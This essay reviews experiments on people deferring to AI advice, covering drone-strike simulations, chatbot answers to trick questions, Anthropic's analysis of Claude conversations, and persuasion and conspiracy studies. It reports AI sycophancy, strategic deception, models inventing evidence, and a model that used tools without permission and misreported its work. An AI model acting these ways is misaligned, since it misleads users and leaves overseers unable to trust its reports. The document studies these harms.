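Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked volunteers to imagine that they were operating an armed drone. Each volunteer saw eight grey pictures of places for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol showing whether it contained enemy fighters or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the volunteer then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

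They did this 12 times, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children. The robot told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, but not that it was agreeing and disagreeing at random.

In the first experiment, 135 people met either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. They changed 58.3 per cent of the answers it disputed. In the second, 423 people took part online and changed 67.3 per cent. When the robot agreed with them, people kept their answers about 98 per cent of the time. Its objections reduced the share of correct answers from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. People changed their decisions about whether to fire about as often as they changed their answers.

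These reversal rates cover all the answers the robot disputed, including wrong ones that people were right to change. The published figures allow a rough estimate for correct answers alone. If the robot disputed right and wrong answers equally often, people in the first experiment gave up about 53 per cent of the correct answers it disputed and 72 per cent of the wrong ones. The same calculation doesn't work for the second experiment, because it implies that people gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones, and Holbrook and colleagues found the opposite. The best estimate is therefore that people gave up about half of the correct answers the robot disputed, though the share in the second experiment may be higher.

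It is less clear that these people were unreasonable. They had seen the pictures only briefly, and those in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at the task well above their own. Somebody who is right 72 per cent of the time should follow a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time. Their mistake was to believe, without evidence, that the robot was that good.

Their one clue was how often the robot disagreed with them. A robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would have disputed about four of their 12 answers, and this one disputed six. But few people would notice a difference of two, and anyone who did might have concluded that she, not the robot, was guessing.

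People who changed their answers had been less confident in their original answers than people who kept theirs. In the first experiment, they were no more confident after changing than before. They seem to have followed the robot's suggestion without being convinced it was right, which is closer to practical authority than to epistemic authority. But people who thought the robot was intelligent followed it more, so politeness wasn't the only reason. The robot's appearance hardly mattered, as people changed their answers 65.1 per cent of the time when a machine showed its verdicts in a text box, compared with 67.9 per cent for the humanoid.

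People may be less willing to follow a machine on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following it blindly, but people rarely describe their own behaviour that way. Both results could be right, since a person may trust a machine to remember a picture but not to decide how many deaths are acceptable.

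### Wrong answers to trick questions

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven questions like this, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the first of three studies, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation either way.

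People working alone answered 45.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent right when its answer was wrong. They consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

The last figure overstates how often people obeyed the chatbot. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to come up with on their own, so many who "followed" it would have been wrong anyway. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Accuracy fell by 14 percentage points across all the questions on which the chatbot was wrong, including those where people never opened it. If the chatbot affected answers only when people opened it, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27 of every 100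 consultations.

Access to the chatbot helped on balance, even though it was wrong about half the time. People who had it got about 51 per cent of the questions right overall, compared with 46 per cent for people working alone. Its correct answers helped many people who would otherwise have been wrong, and its wrong answers often did no extra harm.

The effect on confidence is more worrying, because people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it. On average, people with the chatbot were 77.0 per cent confident in their answers, compared with 65.3 per cent for those without it. That is a rise of about 12 points, while accuracy rose by about five. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

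In the second study, with 485 people, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy generally but didn't make people noticeably worse at telling the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones. In the third, with 450 people, half the participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent for the other participants. But they still got only 45.5 per cent of questions right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent when they answered without it. Shaw and Nave gave the same people both the money and the feedback, so the study can't show which of the two helped.

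Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treat it as their own. They distinguish it from offloading a task, as when someone uses a calculator but still decides what to calculate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI as human, places the boundary between the two where the AI's output replaces the user's judgement instead of supporting it.

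The distinction is useful, but the experiments recorded which answers people gave, not how carefully they had thought about them. A participant who read the chatbot's explanation, considered it and found it convincing would look the same in the results as one who copied the answer. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the school where Shaw and Nave work, reports their claim that AI is now a third mode of human thought, as influential as intuition and deliberation. That claim isn't needed to explain the results, which would look much the same if people had simply trusted a source they expected to be good at puzzles.

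A related experiment allowed people to decline to answer questions. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people declined less often after seeing an AI's answer, even when the answer was wrong and they had a financial reason to be accurate. People might trust the AI, or having an answer in front of them might make it seem less risky to commit to one. Fluent wording might also keep them from noticing doubts that would otherwise make them pause. The experiment did not test which explanation is right. The researchers chose questions that the AI would almost always get wrong, so it is unknown whether people would behave the same way with an AI that was usually right.

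An AI can also make people overconfident by agreeing with them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover the rule behind some numbers. When an AI gave them examples that fitted their own guess, they became more confident but found the rule less often.

### Why people sometimes reject good advice

Psychologists used to worry more that people would reject good advice from algorithms. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting errors often chose a human forecaster instead, even when the algorithm had done better, which they called algorithm aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported "algorithm appreciation", in which laypeople gave advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experts gave algorithmic advice less weight. *The effects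 of personality and locus of control on trust*, a study based on a card game, associates appreciation with inexperience with the machine. It adds that people seem to use automation mainly where they still feel largely in control.

These findings are compatible if people start by trusting machines and lose that trust when they see them fail. Experiments with language models support this explanation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions about science, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true. The adviser was right in the first four conversations for some participants and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth, it disagreed with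 every participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't.

The table gives the share of participants who accepted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. In the first two rows, participants had been unsure of their own answer, and the adviser was right about half the time. In the last two, participants had answered correctly, with 95 per cent confidence on average, and the adviser was always wrong.

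| | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, learned the correct answers | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, did not learn them | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right, learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right, did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Participants who never learned the correct answers followed a consistently wrong adviser about as often as a consistently right one. The gap between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be due to chance. In the experiment with unsure participants, those with the worse adviser noticed that it made more errors but followed it anyway.

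Participants who learned the correct answers followed a bad adviser less, but they also followed a good adviser more when it was wrong. Two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer, though they had been almost certain of it, because an adviser that had been right four times argued against it. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the false prophet concern and to the warning in Deuteronomy 13 about the prophet whose sign comes true.

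Feedback didn't help participants judge the adviser's motives. In the first experiment, participants who knew that their adviser had usually been wrong thought mistakes were about as likely an explanation as the real one, which was that someone had told it to mislead them.

### Knowledge, reasons and stakes

Jones and colleagues also compared language models with human advisers. People accepted the model's answer in 83 per cent of conversations and the human's in 65 per cent, and nearly everyone who had talked to the model could tell that it was an AI. But earlier errors reduced acceptance of the model's answers more. In the fifth conversation, 90 per cent accepted its answer if it had always been right before, but only 55 per cent did if it had been wrong half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference that could be chance. Dietvorst's finding therefore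 seems to hold for language models too, since people penalise a machine heavily for its errors, though they have no reason to if they can't see them.

Knowing something about the subject also protects people. In all four experiments, the more confident participants had been in their own answers, the less often the adviser changed their minds. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, before the adviser had a track record, participants discussed questions they felt confident about and accepted 84 per cent of its true claims and 57 per cent of its false ones. On questions where they had been unsure, they accepted true and false claims at about the same rate. This is a problem because people most often ask an adviser about things they don't know.

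An adviser that gives reasons is more persuasive. Jones and colleagues gave some participants only a one-line message stating an answer. In the final round, 17 per cent of them accepted it, compared with 42 per cent of those who had a conversation. Reasons also helped people tell truth from falsehood, although they made false claims more convincing too. In earlier rounds without feedback, participants who had conversations accepted 81 per cent of true claims and 48 per cent of false ones, while those who saw only the one-line message accepted 25 per cent of true claims and 32 per cent of false ones.

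In the drone experiments, by contrast, a text box that gave no reasons swayed volunteers nearly as much as a talkative robot did. The volunteers had only a fading memory of a picture to rely on, so reasons wouldn't have given them much to judge. Reasons probably matter most when people know enough to follow an argument but not enough to spot its flaws.

The effect of higher stakes is harder to judge. Talk of dead children didn't stop Holbrook's volunteers from changing their minds, though they were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* concludes that stakes help determine whether an AI's answer replaces a person's judgement or only informs it. But no experimenter can put someone's marriage or pension at risk, and people may be much more careful with those than with a 20-cent bonus. They may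 also be more anxious, which could make them more eager to be told what to do.

### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025 to find out how often a chatbot might lead people to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values. For example, someone deciding whether to support a building project might wrongly believe that the site is scrubland. She might know that it is a forest but adopt the chatbot's view that jobs matter more than trees. Or she might care about the forest but send an official comment, drafted by the chatbot, that doesn't express her view.

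A conversation rarely shows what someone's values are or what they did next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for these harms, rating it none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential for false beliefs was severe if, for instance, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. For values, it was severe if the user systematically left moral judgements to Claude, and for actions, if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. One Claude model filtered out mostly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest, so the researchers didn't have to read users' conversations.

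Severe potential for harm was rare. According to Anthropic's summary, it occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate potential, which occurred in about 1 in 113 conversations for actions, is also relevant to the false prophet concern because it includes users who regularly ask Claude to make significant decisions. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

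The severe cases mostly involved people who wanted to be told what to think or do. They asked whether they were in the wrong, or what to write to a partner, and Claude gave a verdict or a complete script. The users seldom objected. Claude most often led users toward false beliefs by agreeing too readily with something they already suspected, and less often by making things up. Anthropic describes these users as voluntarily ceding their judgement, with Claude "obliging rather than redirecting".

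Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 1 in 2,100), and that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent (about 1 in 5,600). Some users had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners or relatives and immediately regretted it, with complaints such as "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret. Sharma and colleagues treat these rates as minimums, because someone who regrets taking advice may never come back to say so.

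### Whether the problem is growing

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a different sample, more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

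Part of the increase came from more people discussing personal subjects, but the rates also rose within those subjects. It is still unclear whether people relied on Claude more. As Claude got better at routine tasks, for example, fewer people may have complained about its failures there, which would have made personal conversations a larger share of the sample. Users may also have become more willing to talk about their troubles.

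Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms. The rate was below average when users seemed to have acted on the advice and regretted it, but still above average when they had apparently acted on false beliefs. A company that relied on these ratings would therefore detect some of the harm but see much of the rest rated positively.

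### How much the rates can bear

The measurements have several weaknesses. They cover one company's product, and about 40 per cent of the conversations involved software. A chatbot that people use mainly for companionship or personal advice would probably have higher rates. Anthropic also makes Claude and used it to rate the conversations, although two of the paper's four authors work elsewhere.

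Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of human raters' ratings. This is a weak test on a four-level scale, because "moderate" and "severe" are only one level apart. Moderate potential for harmful actions was about 50 times as common as severe potential, so if the model had wrongly raised 2 per cent of the moderate cases to severe, those errors would account for nearly all the severe ones. The filter would have lowered the count, since it wrongly removed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The figure of 1 in 6,000 is therefore best read as "rare" and is too uncertain to compare closely with the other two figures.

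The study also doesn't show whether the advice was bad. Suppose a woman describes her husband's violence, and Claude calls him abusive and tells her to leave. The rating model might classify this as a severe risk to her values because Claude made the judgement for her, even though a friend or a social worker might have said the same. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself.

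### Masters, gurus and prophets

Sharma and colleagues also counted cases of authority projection, in which a user treats Claude as a superior. Severe cases occurred in about 1 in 3,900 conversations. Some of these users called Claude "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. Authority projection was rarer than the study's other three warning signs, which were emotional attachment, dependence on the chatbot and personal vulnerability. But authority projection and attachment had the strongest association with signs of actual harm.

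Even 1 in 3,900 probably overstates how many people were submitting to Claude's authority. When the researchers sorted 539 conversations with moderate or severe authority projection, Claude's most common role was expert or mentor. In the next most common group, the *user* was the master, and the rating model had counted these conversations by mistake. Other users were engaged in creative or sexual role play, and such a user may call Claude "Master" but ignore its advice about real decisions. Severe cases were also about twice as common as moderate ones, the reverse of the pattern for the other warning signs. The ratings may reflect dramatic titles more than real obedience.

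A smaller group within those 539 conversations involved users who treated Claude as divine, calling it "goddess" or "Lord". This literal form of the false prophet concern was very rare in the sample. In another pattern, users claimed to be prophets, shamans or God, and Claude confirmed it in capital letters. McArthur's prediction that "everyone will be a prophet" describes these conversations better than the idea of a machine with followers, because the revelation came from the user and the chatbot gave bad advice by agreeing with it.

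Some users have treated their chatbot as a being with a message for the world. In a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez described chatbots that took on mystical personas, often talking about spirals and awakening, and users who then spread the chatbots' writings online. Some people call these beliefs "Spiralism".

These cases resemble what the sociologist Max Weber called charismatic authority, in which followers obey a leader because they believe he has extraordinary gifts, and only as long as they believe it. A chatbot can sustain that belief unusually well because it is available at any hour and can tell each follower that he is the one who understands. But it usually has to adapt to what the follower wants to hear, which most prophets in the Bible refused to do, so it may be hard to tell whether the chatbot or the follower is leading.

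Lopez found her cases by searching online accounts, mainly on Reddit. Such a search can show that the phenomenon exists and what it looks like, but not how common it is, because it misses people who worship a chatbot in private, and one enthusiast may run several accounts.

### How often it happens, and what experiments leave out

A low rate per conversation can still mean many cases. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At the rates they measured, about 76,000 of these would carry a severe risk of false beliefs, and by the same arithmetic about 26,000 would involve severe authority projection. These figures count conversations, not people. The 26,000 could come from 26,000 users who had one such conversation each, or from a few thousand who had several that day. The second group would be in more danger, but we can't tell the two apart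 because the study looked at each conversation separately.

The rates of 50 or 80 per cent in the experiments measure how often people followed bad advice once the AI had given it, and the researchers made sure that it did. The rates can therefore make following bad advice seem far more common than it is. If an assistant gets two answers in 100 wrong and its users accept 80 per cent of those, they accept fewer than two wrong answers in every 100. They may still make fewer errors than they would have made alone, as did the doctor who always followed the more accurate AI.

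Most of the experiments also prevented participants from checking the advice. Jones and colleagues told people not to use Google or textbooks and excluded anyone who admitted to it. Shaw and Nave gave their online participants a similar instruction. This was necessary to measure the adviser's influence, but it left people with only their own reasoning, which was often too weak to catch a confidently stated error. The experiments don't show how many people would have looked something up if they had been allowed to.

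In other ways the experiments may understate the danger. The participants had known their adviser for less than an hour, and in the drone studies it had no track record. A person who has used an assistant for two years has seen it succeed hundreds of times, mostly on small matters. Jones and colleagues found that seeing four successes made people much more likely to give up a correct belief, but nobody has tested the effect of four hundred. Experiments with correct answers also cannot show what happens when someone asks whether to leave a marriage or change religion, where the one thing that reliably made participants more careful would be missing.

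## Whether a more capable AI is a more trustworthy one

A more capable AI makes fewer honest mistakes because it knows more. The driver's next assistant may know about the flooded lane, and the finance ministry's next adviser may point out the danger of short loans. But much of the training that makes a system more capable does little to improve its candour or its aims, and some of it makes them worse. Following an AI without checking may therefore not become safer as capability rises.

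### What training can score

Developers improve language models partly through reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This works best when scoring is quick and reliable, as it is for code that can be tested or sums that can be checked. Nobody can quickly and reliably score the advice that a woman should leave her husband, because the results take years to appear and she never sees the life she would have had if she had stayed.

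A model can get much better at mathematics while its marriage advice improves only a little. Careful reasoning helps with both, so some of the gain probably carries over, but the mathematics scores don't show how much.

Persuasion is much easier to score than wisdom. A researcher can measure it by asking people for their opinion before and after a ten-minute conversation with a model. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, note that reinforcement learning has produced systems that play Go better than the people who trained them. They think it could also produce arguments that persuade people for reasons the developers don't understand. Companies already collect some of the scores this training would need, such as clicks and signs of users' mood.

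### Approval as a substitute for truth

When developers can't score whether an answer is true, they can still score whether people like it. Barnes warned in 2021 that this could produce an assistant that is accurate about train times but flattering about politics. Suppose a company trains an assistant on 100 questions, and its raters can check the answers to 60 of them. They approve only correct answers to those 60. On the other 40, they approve 80 per cent of pleasing answers and 60 per cent of candid ones. An assistant that answers the 60 correctly and the 40 candidly gets 84 approvals. If it gives pleasing answers to the 40 instead, it gets 92, so the training rewards sycophancy.

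The assistant has to treat the questions that raters can check differently from the rest to get those 92 approvals. A less capable assistant might only be able to give pleasing answers to every question or candid answers to every question. If pleasing answers were correct on half of the 60 checkable questions, it would get 62 approvals by pleasing and up to 84 by being candid, so training would push it towards candour. In this example, extra capability makes the assistant less trustworthy, and people who tested it on questions they could check wouldn't notice.

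The company could reverse the result by hiring experts to rate the 40 answers or by telling its raters to reward candour. But it might not want to, because its customers might prefer the flattery. Claude's users, for instance, gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that Sharma and colleagues considered potentially harmful.

### When the system could have told the truth

A system may also be able to give the right answer but give a different one because of its instructions or training. Jones and Bergen call this strategic deception. A strategically deceptive system can give true answers when it is rewarded for them, but it gives false ones when those bring more reward. This definition avoids the dispute over whether language models have beliefs or intentions, and it separates deception from ordinary error. A system that learns more medicine will make fewer mistakes about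 drugs, but it could still recommend the wrong drug if its training rewarded sales.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, internal tests showed that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes used outside tools without asking, even where that could be unsafe, and its explanations of what it had done were less reliable. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

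Jain described a trade-off. The new model was less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Training against laziness could also have discouraged the model from asking permission, because a test that records only whether the task was completed gives the same low score to a model that stops to ask and one that gives up. This is only a guess at the cause, which OpenAI said it would investigate. The company plans to keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, which suggests it expects better training to fix the problem.

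Astra is a clear example of a product whose more capable version was less trustworthy. But the evidence is a newspaper's account of a company's own tests, without published figures, and "deception" could mean anything from a deliberate-looking lie to a careless summary. Astra was also meant largely for carrying out tasks, and its inaccurate reports are more relevant to advice than its use of tools. If an adviser claims to have compared three sources when it looked at none, a user who asks how it reached its answer will be falsely reassured.

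The case is also partly reassuring, since OpenAI found the problem and gave up a launch because of it. But a company can only respond this way to faults that its tests can detect.

### What makes an AI persuasive

Researchers have measured one capability, persuasion, together with one part of trustworthiness, accuracy. The largest such test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The models used one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or supplying facts. Another model checked 466,769 of their factual claims, and its ratings agreed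 well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

Supplying facts was the most persuasive approach, moving opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the listener, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4 points.

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o focused on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent when it used other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a listener's mind most, and used it to choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This made two open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced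 their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The effect is small, but it shows that models can become less accurate when developers train them for persuasion without also scoring accuracy.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with ten times the computing power of the largest ones they tested would be only 1.6 points more persuasive. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o had a larger effect. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. How a company finishes training a model may therefore matter more than the model's size.

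They also estimated the effect of combining all the most persuasive features in one AI. It would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 in the experiments. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with an average of fewer than six claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. A listener would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

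The falsehoods don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, but that test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the experiments, however, inaccurate claims added nothing to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The falsehoods may appear because a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of true ones.

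### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In 18,978 text conversations, 6,923 people talked to an AI or a human persuader, or had a neutral chat as a control. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy questions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

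The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points and ordinary people by 8.2. No human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still lost, by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. They drew level only when the researchers made the AI write at roughly their speed and length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Its advantage seems to have come more from supplying a lot of information quickly than from superhuman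 charm.

In the last experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. Conversations with the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the neutral chat, and conversations with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity.

These effects mostly wore off. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, people who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no longer giving measurably more. This is reassuring about single conversations but less so about an assistant that people consult every day, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations sustain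 the effect.

The experiments also didn't test whether people defer to an AI because they see it as an authority, which is the concern behind the name "false prophet". Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell people whether they were talking to a human or a machine, so the AI's advantage came from its arguments and owed little to any belief in its superior knowledge. Someone who already regards an AI as an authority might be easier to persuade.

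### Whether truth has an advantage

An AI that can persuade anyone of anything is less dangerous if it persuades people more easily of what is true. There is good reason to expect this, because true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them and, as Mercier argues, people distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. If AI makes arguments very easy to produce, the side with the better arguments should win.

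A liar can make up whichever "fact" would be most convincing, an option an honest speaker doesn't have. A listener who can't look anything up during the conversation has to judge both by how they sound.

Early results were encouraging. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted at least two months. According to Jones and Bergen, they attributed this partly to the AI's knowledge of obscure versions of each theory. But the experiment tested only an AI arguing against the theories, so it couldn't show whether an AI arguing for them would be just as persuasive.

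In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated how likely it was to be true, and discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows how far the conversations moved belief on a 100-point scale, and how many of the AI's claims were false when it argued for the theory.

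| AI model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

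Truth had no consistent advantage except where the researchers required accuracy. Making more false claims didn't make a model more persuasive either, since Gemini made the most and persuaded people least of the three newer models. Costello and colleagues conclude that people respond to claims that look like facts because they can't check them mid-conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) likewise found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that people whose partner had told them more falsehoods were hardly any more likely to suspect it.

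One participant thought it 49 per cent likely that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, the participant's estimate rose to 99 per cent. It fell to 10 per cent after a second conversation exposed the false claims. Participants generally ended up believing the theories less than they had at the start. Costello and colleagues reasonably find this encouraging, since it shows that corrections work. But this participant seems to have agreed with whichever AI spoke last, and people outside an experiment may never have a second conversation that corrects the first.

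The truth had two other advantages. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. When asked to write a social media post about the theory, people also became much less willing to share posts supporting it after the AI had argued against it. Arguing in its favour had much less effect on what they would share, even when it had changed what they believed. They may have been protecting their reputations, which are not at stake when someone asks a chatbot for advice in private.

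In the experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues, true claims did better than false ones, but only on questions people felt confident about. Costello and colleagues, who found no general advantage for truth, deliberately chose theories people were unsure about. So truth probably has an advantage with listeners who know something about the subject and little or none with those who don't.

In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions, as the false prophet concern implies. But people who used AI often were harder to persuade. They may have seen it make mistakes, or people who are hard to persuade may be more inclined to use it.

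It is less clear whether people prefer an AI that misleads them. In the first two experiments, participants rated the arguments of the AI that promoted the conspiracy theory higher and found it less adversarial, perhaps because it told them their suspicions were justified. A company that trained on such ratings would reward sycophancy. However, the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments gives the opposite result, so the finding from the first two needs confirming.

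### The case that capability brings accuracy

In all these experiments, somebody instructed the AI to persuade. Ordinary assistants usually have no such instruction, and there are good reasons to think that capable ones are becoming more accurate.

When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open-source models of different sizes the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre España was therefore too sweeping in saying of the persuasion results that persuasiveness and truthfulness "do not grow together; they diverge". But accuracy did fall when someone pushed the models to be more persuasive, or when companies used different methods for the final stage of training. For example, GPT-4.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher than that of the much older GPT-3.5.

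The best recent evidence for the optimists is GPT-5.2, the fourth of the newer models that Costello and colleagues tested. Given the same instruction to promote conspiracy theories, with permission to invent evidence, it complied in only 21 per cent of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent and refused in most of the rest. Only 3.6 per cent of its claims were false, and people who talked to it ended up believing the theory 14 points less. A very capable model can therefore resist an instruction to mislead and still be persuasive.

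But Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 were also among the most advanced models at the time, and between 41 and 89 per cent of the claims they made under the same instruction were false. Differences that large between models of roughly similar ability must come mostly from their developers' choices. GPT-5.2 was an OpenAI model, as GPT-6.1 Astra would have been, so a company's success with one model doesn't guarantee success with the next. The two sets of tests measured different things, though, and Astra might also have refused to promote conspiracy theories.

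Trustworthy advice also requires calibration, which means that a system's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated adviser is 70 per cent sure of each answer in a group, about 70 per cent of those answers are right, and its user knows when to look further. The instruction to use only accurate arguments reduced GPT-4o's false claims when promoting conspiracy theories from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent. This is some indirect evidence about calibration, because such a drop would be unlikely if the model had no way to tell its false claims from its true ones. A more capable model should be better at this.

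Users may not benefit from this ability unless the system expresses its doubts. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the AI used fewer hedging and emphatic words than the human persuaders, so its wording gave people little help in judging how sure to be. Companies could ask their systems to be more candid, and GPT-4o's response to a simple instruction suggests this might not be difficult.

Even then, an accurate AI isn't necessarily trustworthy. GPT-4o could promote conspiracy theories when most of what it said was true. In the most accurate quarter of conversations with the standard version, belief in the theory still rose by 11.5 points. It did this by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A financial adviser could do the same by truthfully describing a fund's three good years and omitting the bad fourth one. Fact-checkers who scored each of his claims would find no errors,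 because their scores wouldn't account for what he left out.

Optimists are probably right that a more capable AI is more trustworthy on questions with checkable answers, such as drug doses and tax rules, and these are a large part of what people ask. Fact-checkers can't score advice about a marriage or a war, so improvements in measured accuracy are much weaker evidence that such advice is trustworthy.

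### Right answers without reasons

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that chatbots can do harm even when their answers are right. They describe a condition called "Epistemia", in which plausible-sounding text takes the place of evaluating whether it is true. Search engines gave people a list of documents and left them to judge which to believe, whereas a chatbot gives them a single finished answer, so they can feel that they know something without having done the work of finding out. Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect this harm to get worse as systems become more convincing.

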